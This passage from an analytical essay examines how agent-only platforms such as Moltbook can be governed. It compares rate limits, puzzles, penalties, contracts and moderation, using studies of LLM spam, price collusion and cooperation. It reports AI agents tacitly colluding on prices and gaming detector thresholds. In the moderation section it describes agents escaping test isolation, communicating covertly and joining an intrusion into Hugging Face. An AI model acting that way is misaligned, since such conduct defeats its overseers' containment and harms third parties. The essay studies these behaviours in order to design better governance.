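| February 8 | In their first 24 hours, agents may make 3 posts and 20 comments and start 1 community | New agents' first-day actions fall by 88% |
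| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in "general", the main community | Daily crypto posts there fall by 83% |
| February 25 | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post becomes visible, and may follow others more freely | Posts rise by 160%, and the spam rate by 87% |
| About March 1 | A rewritten checklist tells agents not to post just because time has passed | Posts fall by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that "hard constraints" such as caps and filters work, but that "soft guidance" such as advice to upvote good posts doesn't, at least until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. They add that content filters become less effective as agents find ways around them.

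The archived files show what Moltbook told agents, but not what its server enforced. The test also had no control group of agents under the old rules, which matters because the platform was changing rapidly for other reasons. The number of posts claiming MBC-20 tokens surged and then fell, Moltbook carried out a mass deletion on February 9, and the rush of new agents at launch ended.

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% after the February 5 change, and suggest that more frequent visits produced more posts than the agents could comment on. But the week after the change included the peak of the token claims, which rarely receive comments, so the share would have fallen sharply even if agents had treated ordinary posts as before.

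### The comment limit

Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that a later influx of agents hid the comment limit's effect. A simpler explanation is that the server wasn't enforcing the limit. Ayan counted 4.4 million comments on February 5. At the limit of 100 comments each, that would have taken at least 44,000 agents, but Zerhoudi and colleagues never found more than 33,790 active on one day. The two datasets aren't equally complete, so this comparison is only suggestive.

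The timing of individual agents' actions also suggests that the limit was not enforced. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their data. About 26% of the gaps between these agents' actions were shorter than one second, although the rule required 20 seconds between comments. The busiest agent took 58,995 actions in at most 40 days, or nearly 1,500 a day. Some of these actions were posts, and a few may date from before January 31, but these exceptions seem unlikely to explain the pattern.

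So the lack of an effect isn't evidence against rate limits. The server seems to have enforced some limits at other times, since the research agents that woke every 20 minutes ran into them.

### The caps on new agents

The 88% fall is the most striking result in the study. New agents averaged 32.9 actions on their first day before the caps and 4.0 afterwards. But nearly all of the fall was in comments:

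| Average per new agent on the first day | Before February 8 | After February 8 | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3.78 | 3.57 | 3 |
| Comments | 29.13 | 0.39 | 20 |

The average of 3.57 posts shows that the server didn't hold every agent to three. Either the server didn't enforce the cap or many of these agents were exempt. For example, an operator could have registered an agent in January and first used it in February, when it no longer counted as new.

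The number of comments fell much further than the cap required. A cap of 20 would bring the average down to 0.39 only if about 2% of new agents had written practically all the comments, at roughly 1,500 each. That is possible on a site with a few extremely active bots, but the "after" group was more probably full of agents set up to claim tokens, which had no reason to comment and would have written few comments under any rules. The week after the caps included February 9, when token claims peaked and Ayan found a surge of first-time posters.

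This could also explain why new agents posted in fewer communities after the change, an average of 1.04 instead of 1.42, since an agent that only claims tokens can do so in one community.

### The ban on crypto posts

Zerhoudi and colleagues call the February 14 change a "content filter", but they found only a sentence in an instruction file telling agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion, NFTs or "financial spam" in the main community. They give no evidence that the server rejected such posts.

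Crypto posts on Moltbook fell from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but their share of all posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures suggest that other posts also fell sharply, from about 35,300 a day to about 7,500.

| Posts a day in the main community | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 24,055 | 4,167 | –83% |
| Everything else | about 35,300 | about 7,500 | –79% |

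Posts that the ban didn't cover fell by 79%, almost as much as the 83% fall in crypto posts. If crypto posts had also fallen by 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167. The ban might therefore account for that difference, a reduction of about 18%, but not for the whole 83%.

The share of crypto posts continued to fall, to 15.1% in the week before February 25. The ban may have had a delayed effect, but the token craze was also fading. The share jumped to 53.1% the following week, although nothing in the study suggests that Moltbook had withdrawn the ban. An operator who has set up an agent to claim tokens can easily ignore a ban written in a file.

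### Puzzles before posting

Moltbook used puzzles to keep out people and simple scripts, whereas websites normally use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep out programs. Each Moltbook puzzle was a math problem in deliberately garbled text, which a language model can usually read and solve quickly. If an agent failed or took too long, its post stayed pending and didn't appear publicly.

The puzzle can't prove that an agent wrote the post. 10a Labs points out in *When Agents Talk* that a person can solve it by hand or give it to a language model, then post through the same interface that agents use. The puzzle works more like a very small charge per post. At the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, a puzzle that took 300 tokens to read and answer would cost 0.03 cents. This would hardly affect an agent that already uses a model to write its posts. It would be a new expense for a script that pastes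 the same line thousands of times, but too small to stop spam that earns 0.2 cents a post.

After the puzzle appeared in the files on February 25, posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share that Moltbook flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzles failed to reduce spam. They suggest that looser rules on following gave marginal content a wider audience. Those rules arrived at the same time as the puzzle, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

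The daily totals also count posts that agents attempted but never got verified. Applying the reported percentages to the totals gives a different picture:

| Posts a day | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | about 7,300 | about 8,700 | +19% |
| Pending | about 3,500 | about 21,100 | +505% |
| Failed | about 1,300 | about 1,800 | +33% |

Most of the surge never passed the check. If Moltbook hid pending posts from other agents, the puzzle may have kept most of the surge out of their view. The study doesn't report how much of the spam was among the verified posts, so it doesn't show whether the puzzles worked. It is also unclear how well Moltbook hid the pending posts, since the researchers' program could collect them.

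The dates are uncertain too. In the week before February 25, more than a tenth of posts already had a "failed" status, so Moltbook was probably using some form of check before its instruction file described one.

Some of the pending posts came from honest agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reports that its agents' logs contained posts and comments that no one else could see, because the agents had failed a puzzle or run out of time. A spammer can try again with another post, but an honest operator may not notice that anything is wrong.

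### The rewritten checklist

The last change replaced an eight-step checklist with a four-step one. The new checklist made replying to comments on an agent's own posts the top priority. It also included instructions for agents to upvote whatever they "genuinely enjoy" and to "NOT post just because it's been a while." Posts fell from 33,868 a day to 17,616. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop directly to the last instruction.

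This is plausible for agents on the default loop. But the baseline week came straight after February 25, when posts had suddenly more than doubled. The lower figure of 17,616 was still 45% above the level before that surge, so the drop may just reflect the end of the surge. The researchers also place the rewrite around March 1 but divided the data at March 5, the date of the first archived copy. Some agents may therefore have been following the new checklist for several days of the "before" period.

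The other new instructions had little or no measurable effect. The share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%, even though replying was now the top priority. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Four days may be too short to see a change, as the researchers acknowledge about replies. But these results don't support the idea that agents will reliably do something once it is on the checklist.

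### Do hard constraints work better than soft guidance?

If a hard constraint is one that the server enforces, the results don't fit the conclusion. The comment limit had no visible effect, new agents averaged more posts than their cap allowed, and attempted posts rose after Moltbook added the puzzles. The large falls in crypto posts and total posts followed changes that agents read but the server didn't enforce. Zerhoudi and colleagues also count these two changes as hard constraints, so their distinction between hard constraints and other rules depends partly on whether a change seemed to work.

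Moltbook's stated limits often didn't hold, so we can't assume that a published rule is enforced. The ban on crypto promotion had at most a modest effect beyond the general decline. The puzzle left many posts unverified, and may have hidden them, but it didn't stop agents from trying to post. The rewritten checklist may have reduced posting substantially, though this is unproven.

A server that enforces a limit of three posts will certainly stop an account's fourth. It is unclear whether the operator will then use another account, or how much useful activity the limit will block along with the spam.

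Moltbook's owner could test this much better than outside researchers can. For example, it could send a new checklist to a random half of the agents and leave the rest on the old one. It could also randomize an enforced cap, putting all agents with the same owner in the same group so that their owner couldn't move activity between groups. It could also count refused posts from the server's logs, which outside researchers can't do from public data.

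Outsiders could also use existing data to check whether a cap is enforced. If a cap of three posts is enforced, many new agents should have exactly three posts and none should have four. If the number of agents instead declines smoothly past three posts, the cap is probably stated but not enforced.

Later research hasn't tested the rules this way. De Marzo and colleagues' data run to October, but they don't examine individual rule changes. They report that comment counts on spam-flooded threads often stopped at 505, 1,005, 1,505 or 2,005, which they attribute to limits on Moltbook's programming interface. If they are right, the limits capped the floods but didn't prevent them, and 505 comments are enough to bury almost any discussion.

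## Collusion and failed cooperation that break no posting rule

Rate limits and identity binding apply to one account or one owner at a time. Some collective harms would remain even if every account had a different, verified owner and stayed within its quota, because these harms come from the combination of acts that the platform allows individually.

Price collusion is the clearest case. Suppose two agents sell the same service and each posts one price a day. If both learn that undercutting only brings both prices down, they may keep prices high without ever exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues call this tacit collusion, and cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers, although the algorithms had no way to communicate. (They weren't language models.)

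Agents overuse a shared resource when each takes slightly more than a sustainable share. A cap can help only if someone knows how much is safe to take and how many agents will take it. Agents can also settle on a bad convention, such as upvoting everything they read, because each copies what the others do. The scores then become useless even though every vote is within the limit.

### Two firms that divide a market

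Pierucci and colleagues tested their system of public standings and penalties on a simulated market with two firms and two products. A language model runs each firm and decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total per round. The total output of each product then sets its price, an arrangement economists call Cournot competition. Each price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit the two firms make. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm has the reverse costs. The firms can't send each other messages, but they see past prices and quantities and keep notes from round to round.

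If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Either firm could then gain another $200 in the next round by also selling the other's product, so the division lasts only if neither does.

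The experiment compared three regimes:

- **No governance.** The firms try to maximise their profits.
- **A written constitution.** Each firm's prompt also prohibits collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warns that someone may be monitoring. Nothing happens to a firm that disobeys.
- **Public penalties.** A program watches the market and moves firms between public standings. A firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Each round, a notice tells both firms where they stand and how to recover.

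Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pierucci and colleagues scored every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome. In this game, for example, a run counts as severe if a firm puts more than about 84% of its output into one product, compared with 64% in the competitive outcome.

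| | No governance | Written constitution | Public penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with only mild collusion | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |

The constitution had little effect on average, but its effect varied by model. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. The penalties lowered the score for all six pairings. Enforcing them took 427 fines and 303 warnings across the 90 runs.

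The scores measure how the firms divided the market, not what buyers lost. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which this one replicates, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That division would count as severe, but it puts 85 units of each product on sale, so the price is $57.50, below the competitive price.

Profits also suggest that the harm to buyers was modest. Without governance, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run. One of the published notices dates from round 25, so the runs lasted at least 25 rounds and the firms averaged at most $3,193 a round. They would have earned $2,889 a round under competition and $3,600 by dividing the market perfectly. Profits were lower under the penalties, but the fines account for part of the difference.

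### Whether the detector is a moderator

The Oracle, the program that detects collusion, looks for four patterns without using a language model: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. The researchers chose the thresholds from economic theory and adjusted them in pilot runs. Like slashing, this is a built-in rule even though it acts after the event, because software can check each violation.

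But the software can only prove that a firm specialised, which may be innocent. For example, a firm that makes something more cheaply than its rival should make more of it. The researchers could tell normal from excessive specialisation because they had invented the firms' costs and could calculate the competitive outcome. The owner of a real marketplace doesn't know the sellers' costs, so a moderator would have to listen to the sellers' explanations and decide whether a pattern across the whole market was suspicious, instead of judging a single post.

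The experiment is also somewhat circular, because the Oracle penalises the same kinds of concentration that determine the score. The notices advised firms to "Diversify across commodities", and the firms did, but they might have found another way to restrict output that neither the Oracle nor the score would have detected. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds. None of the three regimes gave firms the notices without the fines, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the advice alone. The firms also couldn't escape a fine by returning under a new name.

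### High prices without a cartel

Sellers in a cartel punish anyone who undercuts the others. Prices can also be high when nobody would punish a price cut, and the two situations may need different remedies. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, distinguish them by copying a simulated market partway through. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price by 10%, then compare the rival's behavior in the two markets.

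They trained some small language models against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that kept undercutting them, then paired each model with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair could end up charging about twice their costs and earning about one and a half times the competitive profit. When one model in the first kind of pair cut its price, the other ignored it, so the cut was profitable. In the second kind, the other model could match the cut in full and make it unprofitable, though this held for only four of nine training runs. A new seller willing to undercut would probably break up the first kind of pair but might have more trouble with the second.

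Tran and Yu also tested models without special training. Only one of the nine that set prices, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Most of the other models' high prices came from crude habits. For instance, multiplying the currency unit by ten changed many models' prices relative to the competitive level. Fining such an agent for collusion would make little sense, since it has misread the market.

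Reading the agents' reasoning wouldn't settle the matter either. Some of the open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none of them retaliated. The copying test is more reliable, but a marketplace owner usually can't copy agents that run on their operators' computers.

The platform's owner may be able to weaken collusion by bringing in more sellers, without having to detect it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents and 36% with three, but 11% with four and 3% with five. Combining language models with a simpler kind of learning program also prevented collusion. However, Pierucci and colleagues found that pairing language models from different companies made little difference. The sellers also have to be independent, because five agents with one owner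 can behave like a single seller, so this remedy relies on identity binding.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Colluding sellers cooperate at buyers' expense. Agents that share a resource have the opposite problem. They cooperate too little, because each gains by taking more while the harm falls on everyone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used six language models and four games to compare four mechanisms that could increase cooperation.

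The prisoner's dilemma is the best known of the games. It has the same structure as Friedman and Resnick's game, but cheating is called defecting. The two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets nothing.

In the table, 0% means the models did as well as if everyone had defected, and 100% means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

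| Mechanism | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see their last three rounds | 59% |
| Reputation | Players change partners each round and see a new partner's recent record | 32% |
| Reputation with more history | Players also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved | 23% |
| Mediator | Players can let a program with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
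| Contract | Players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

A simple contract for the prisoner's dilemma would require anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. A lone defector would then get 1 point instead of 3, and each player would score higher by cooperating, whatever the other player did. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate.

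Reputation helped much less than repetition, although Tewolde and colleagues proved that every mechanism can, in theory, support full cooperation between selfish players. The records were accurate and nobody could change names, so this weakness is in addition to the fake ratings and disposable accounts that undermine reputation on real registries. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Friedman and Resnick found that newcomers should start at a disadvantage, whereas the models favored them, which would give even an honest agent a reason to start again under a new name.

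The researchers suggest that free-riding may seem easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can spoil everyone's interactions. The models did worse when they were given more of the history.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others. The result reached at least 99% with each of repetition, mediators and contracts, but fell to 2% without a mechanism. They couldn't run this test for reputation.

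These mechanisms work just as well for a cartel. A contract that penalizes defectors would help five sellers keep their prices up, just as it would help five agents share a fishery. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can be collusion against everyone else. A platform that offers enforceable contracts therefore has to decide which agreements to allow, based on whom each one affects besides its signers.

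### Rules that agents write for themselves

A platform owner can let agents write some of the rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let groups of five agents make laws for a simulated fishery. Each agent needs seven fish a round. The fish left in the lake double after every round, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the group can safely take 50 fish a round and needs only 35.

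Agents propose laws as short computer programs. The software tests each law on a copy of the game and shows voters the results. The law takes effect if a majority votes for it. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, share out savings or expel a member.

When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with this power lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it. Each kind of group had only 40 runs, and the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons.

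When the lake's capacity fell to 56, the group could take only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. Only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of those without laws did. The agents could see that expelling members was a solution, and across all levels of scarcity, about a sixth of their proposals would have expelled a member named in the preview. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches.

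Rehm then took one expulsion law and varied only its details. When the preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, voters approved the law 8% of the time. When the expulsion would happen in a later round, so that the preview showed no one leaving, they approved it 55% of the time. Two thirds of their written reasons mentioned the expulsion, so they hadn't misunderstood the law. In another test, Rehm gave each group a shared reserve of 100 units at the start. This raised the proportion of groups that avoided starvation to 27.5%, and nearly all of these groups distributed the reserve instead of expelling anyone. So whoever designs the ballot and sets the starting conditions can strongly influence the rules that agents supposedly make for themselves.

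*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents voted for with rules that came from outside. In one of its games, six agents each decide how many of their ten tokens to put into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally, so the group gains when everyone contributes, but each agent gains more by keeping its tokens. Agents can also spend a token to punish another agent.

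The outside rules came from an automated search that tried many sets of rules and kept the best. It found that agents should contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't. On a scale with a maximum of about 0.60, groups with these rules scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for groups that voted on their own. None of the 30 voting groups, across three different games, ever proposed paying to punish members. (Their rules did include a 5% penalty for low contributions, and Rehm's agents readily drafted expulsions, so agents aren't unwilling to propose sanctions in general.)

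The researchers then changed the multiplier to 0.75, so contributions lost value in the pool. Groups under the outside rules still had to contribute and scored lowest, at 0.48. Groups with no rules scored 0.51, and the voting groups, which could see the new multiplier, scored 0.54. A platform's built-in rules carry the same risk if the owner tunes them to one set of incentives and those incentives change, as they did on Moltbook when outsiders began rewarding posts with tokens. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with outside rules and letting the agents amend them.

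### Conventions that no single agent prefers

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group of agents comes to agree on a convention. Groups of 24 agents played a naming game in random pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same one and losing 50 if not. Agents remembered only their last five games and weren't told in the prompt that they belonged to a group. Even so, every group settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

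Some letters won more often than chance would explain, even with models that had no preference when tested alone. The researchers traced this effect in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, consistent with no preference. By the third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents used M, others were more likely to succeed with it, and the group settled on it.

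Testing each agent separately before admission wouldn't reveal this kind of bias, and neither would counting posts or verifying owners.

A few agents that refuse to follow a convention can also overturn it. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the letter the group had not settled on, and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48. Identity binding can stop one operator from posing as a large minority, but it can't stop an operator who needs only one account.

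The results may not carry over from harmless letters to more serious conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its expected result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models, which is hard to explain by memory alone. This seems a good defence of the finding about bias, but a weaker defence of the finding that groups reach agreement at all, since groups of every model did.

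### Design changes on a simulated network

How a platform ranks posts is also a built-in rule, and it can affect patterns that a posting limit can't. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network with 500 users, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a personality based on a respondent to an American election survey, and could write posts about the news and repost and follow other users.

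The simulated network quickly developed familiar problems. About 92% of follows were between users on the same political side, and a tenth of the users had at least three quarters of the followers. More partisan users also had slightly more followers. Larooij and Törnberg think reposting drives all of this, because users repost what provokes them and each repost introduces the original author to new followers, who then see and repost more from that author.

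The study tested six design changes, each in a form probably too extreme for a real platform to accept. Showing strangers' posts chronologically instead of by popularity spread attention much more evenly, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. But this strengthened the link between extreme views and influence, perhaps because extreme posts stand out more in an unranked feed. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link and reduced same-side follows to about 87%, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.

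The other four changes did less. Demoting popular posts reduced inequality somewhat, but showing users more posts from the other side hardly changed whom they followed. Hiding follower counts or biographies made little difference to any of the three problems. Larooij and Törnberg didn't test removing posts or banning users, so their results show the limits of redesigning a platform but not whether moderation would do better.

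### How far simulated users stand in for real agents

Researchers usually worry that language models are a poor substitute for people. Larooij and Törnberg warn that their simulation is hard to check against real data and shouldn't be treated as conclusive. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulated users for the more limited purpose of comparing possible changes cheaply before researchers test them on people.

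The participants on an agent-only platform are language models, so part of this worry doesn't apply. Ashery and colleagues say that their agents don't stand in for humans. But the agents in these experiments differ from the ones on Moltbook, which have long-term memories, instructions from their owners, and other tasks to do. Larooij and Törnberg's users also had instructions to act like particular Americans, so their findings about political parties may not apply to agents at all. The finding that attention attracts more attention could well apply, since it needs only users who share what they see and a feed that favours popular posts.

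Results can also change from one generation of models to the next. In CoopEval, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games without any mechanism, while the newer models nearly always defected. A site owner could get better evidence by inviting operators to run copies of their real agents, with their memories and instructions, on a test version of the site.

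## What moderation does that fixed rules cannot

Sellers who quietly divide a market don't break any posting rule, and neither do agents that upvote everything they read. Someone has to notice the pattern and decide that it is harmful. Defenders of moderation think that many abuses more ordinary than these also require someone to make that judgment.

In June 2005 the Los Angeles Times published an editorial on the Iraq War that any reader could rewrite. Vandals filled it with pornography, and the paper took it down in less than 48 hours. Wikipedia is just as open but has survived. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) attributes the difference to moderation, which it defines as "the governance mechanisms that structure participation in a community" to encourage cooperation and prevent abuse.

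Grimmelmann's definition of moderation covers excluding people, charging them, organising content (which includes deleting it) and setting norms. Any of these can happen before or after the act, by hand or automatically. A posting charge is therefore a form of moderation, and Grimmelmann notes that even a $5 registration fee deters casual troublemakers. He says software is cheap to run millions of times and good at tasks that only require counting, but it applies rules more rigidly than people do and can fail everywhere at once.

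Grimmelmann thinks that norms matter most and that software is worst at setting them. When moderators delete a post and say why, other members learn what the site expects. This may work less well on agents, which learn from a deletion only if they or their owners read the notice. It doesn't always work on people either. He cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people wrote worse posts after others had downvoted their earlier ones.

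Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, also questions the contrast between design and removal. She argues that platforms make far too many decisions to get each one right, and that the most important choices come earlier, in the design of the system. She therefore finds it misleading to picture moderation, as people tend to, as a court that applies rules to one post after another and then hears appeals. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) for *The Sunday Show*, she praised a Twitter prompt that asked people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it. Twitter reported that 40% more people opened the article after seeing the prompt.

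Platforms also remove accounts for acting together, even if each post looks harmless. Facebook removed 933 million items in 2021, most of them for behaviour rather than content, according to Cory Doctorow's blog, Pluralistic. Some of these removals may need only a count, which makes them more like a rate limit than a case-by-case judgment.

Grimmelmann and Douek both want someone to be able to look at a new problem and respond to it, but neither wants moderators to make up for bad design one post at a time.

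### When one post does the damage

A quota always lets the first post through, so it does little good if that post contains a working password. This is a danger on Moltbook, where agents have published what look like hundreds of API keys.

Moderators are usually too late as well, since other agents often respond within a minute. Deleting the post keeps later readers from copying the key, but the owner still has to cancel it. A built-in rule works better if the secret has a known format, because the software can block the post before anyone sees it. The rule will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

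Moderation helps more against fraud, because a fraudulent post keeps reaching new victims until someone takes it down. Built-in rules can't detect fraud, but they can limit what it earns, as AgentValve's trust limits do. Someone still has to listen to the victims and warn everyone else.

### Harms that nobody listed

Moltbook's rules said nothing about claiming tokens until outside developers gave agents a reason to do it.

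In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) describes a more serious case. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were each supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. They found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests. Isolation is about as strict as a built-in rule can be, but it failed once the agents found a way around it.

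A moderator can apply a broad standard, such as a ban on disruptive posting, to behavior nobody has seen before. This advantage is much greater for deception than for flooding, because a quota or a charge can limit a new kind of flood just as well. But operators can't tell exactly what a broad standard forbids, and a platform owner could stretch it to cover criticism.

### Spammers who learn the rules

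Once people know how a rule works, they can look for ways around it. Grimmelmann considers openness about the rules riskier for software than for human moderators, because software will allow the same exploit every time. Email filters work partly because spammers don't know exactly how they work. Moderators can respond to a new trick the day they see it, whereas Ethereum's developers needed almost four weeks to reprice the operations an attacker was exploiting.

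Some built-in rules give attackers less to learn. Rewording a post may get it past a duplicate filter, but it doesn't reduce the cost of publishing the post. Moderators can also be predictable. If a platform uses a publicly available language model to review posts, a spammer can test wordings on the same model until one passes.

Secrecy also hurts innocent people. Grimmelmann gives the example of website owners who can't find out why their sites dropped in Google's rankings. An operator whose agent's posts stop appearing has the same problem.

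### Mistakes and appeals

Software rarely miscounts, but enforcing a limit correctly can still silence an honest heavy user like eudaemon_0. A moderator could make an exception. The platform could also sell larger allowances, but that wouldn't help someone whose one important post a filter has blocked.

*Content Moderation Online* (Chiao and Harel, 2023) describes prevention as a form of censorship, whereas punishment condemns something that has already happened. This difference in timing affects who can notice a mistake. If moderators wrongly remove a post that others have read, someone may object, but if software wrongly blocks it before publication, the agent that wrote it may be the only one who knows, and it may not tell its owner.

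Appeals are a less reliable remedy than they seem. Douek told Hendrix that Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, had received 20 appeals from users seeking to restore their own posts for every one seeking to remove someone else's. She saw no reason to think that Facebook wrongly removed posts 20 times as often as it wrongly left them up, since people care more about their own posts. She would rather prevent bias at the source, for instance by keeping staff who lobby governments out of decisions about particular posts.

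In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to Douek, Klonick objects that individual decisions are an essential part of any moderation system, and that users' procedural rights were hard to win. Both points seem right. Appeals protect particular people, but they are a poor measure of how well the whole system works.

Agents would make the volume problem worse, because an agent can appeal every removal with almost no effort. One person would need about 830 hours to review 10,000 appeals at five minutes each. A platform could ask for a small bond with each appeal and return it if the appeal succeeds.

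### Moltbook's clean-up in February 2026

The largest known use of moderation on an agent-only platform followed the flood of token claims on Moltbook. For *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected the site's posts on February 9 and again on February 16. They found 57,093 posts from the first collection missing from the second and concluded that the platform had deleted them. Of these, 86.8% matched their spam criteria, which included words such as "mint" and "CLAW".

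| | January 27 to February 6 | February 7 to 9 | February 10 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts collected, including those later deleted | 190,771 | 79,227 | 23,199 |
| Deleted posts | 2,179 | 54,914 | None known |
| Spam among the remaining posts | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Average comments on remaining posts, excluding spam | 31.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

Before the deletion, 62.6% of the posts from February 7 to 9 were spam. Afterwards, 1.0% were. (The last column shows no deletions because those posts appear only in the second collection, so there was nothing to compare them with.)

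Moltbook introduced caps on new accounts around the same time as the deletion, so their effects are hard to separate. The caps appeared in the instruction files on February 8, and token claims peaked the next day, so the caps didn't prevent the flood. They also couldn't remove existing posts, so that effect came from the deletion. But the caps, the deletion and a fall in the tokens' value could each explain why agents made fewer claims afterwards.

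Other data suggest that the clean-up was less complete than these figures imply. Ayan's count of token posts for February 9 is more than six times the total number of posts Chen and colleagues collected for that day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that cryptocurrency posts still made up more than a third of all posts in the week after February 14. Their category is broader than spam, but the difference is large. Chen and colleagues' second collection may have missed many token posts that were still on the site.

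The deletion may also have removed ordinary conversation. About 7,500 of the deleted posts didn't match the spam criteria, though some of these were probably spam that used other words.

It is unclear whether the deletion punished anyone. If the outside program had already credited the tokens, an operator kept them even after the post was gone. Removing spam reduces the gain from it only if it happens before the spammer gets paid.

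Conversation didn't recover either. Chen and colleagues conclude that effective moderation alone doesn't restore engagement. But activity was already falling before the flood of spam, and nobody knows how much further it would have fallen if the spam had stayed.

Moltbook needed human judgment to decide that token claims were unwanted. Once its owner had made that decision, software could have found nearly all of the claims by their fixed code, without a person having to judge each of 57,000 posts.

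### Combining rules with judgment

In most practical designs, software handles the high-volume work, and a person or a language model decides the questions that can't be settled by counting.

| Design | What the software does | What someone has to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of first posts | Holds a new account's first few posts | Whether they are acceptable | An operator can begin with harmless posts |
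| Deposit with a reviewer | Takes the deposit after a ruling | Whether the agent broke the rule | The reviewer may be wrong or biased |
| Emergency limits | Tightens every quota during a surge | When the emergency begins and ends | The limits block honest posts too |
| Weighted reports | Gives less weight to unreliable reporters | Whether a report is true | Reporters may return under new names |

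Facebook has used emergency limits, which it calls "break-glass" measures, at tense moments such as before some elections. It slows the spread of posts and enforces its rules more strictly, accepting that it will wrongly restrict more harmless posts. Douek thinks this can be a reasonable tradeoff, but told Hendrix that outsiders need data to check the company's claims about it. An agent platform could impose such limits automatically when posts per minute pass some threshold, though an attacker could then trigger them to silence everyone else.

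### Agents that report one another

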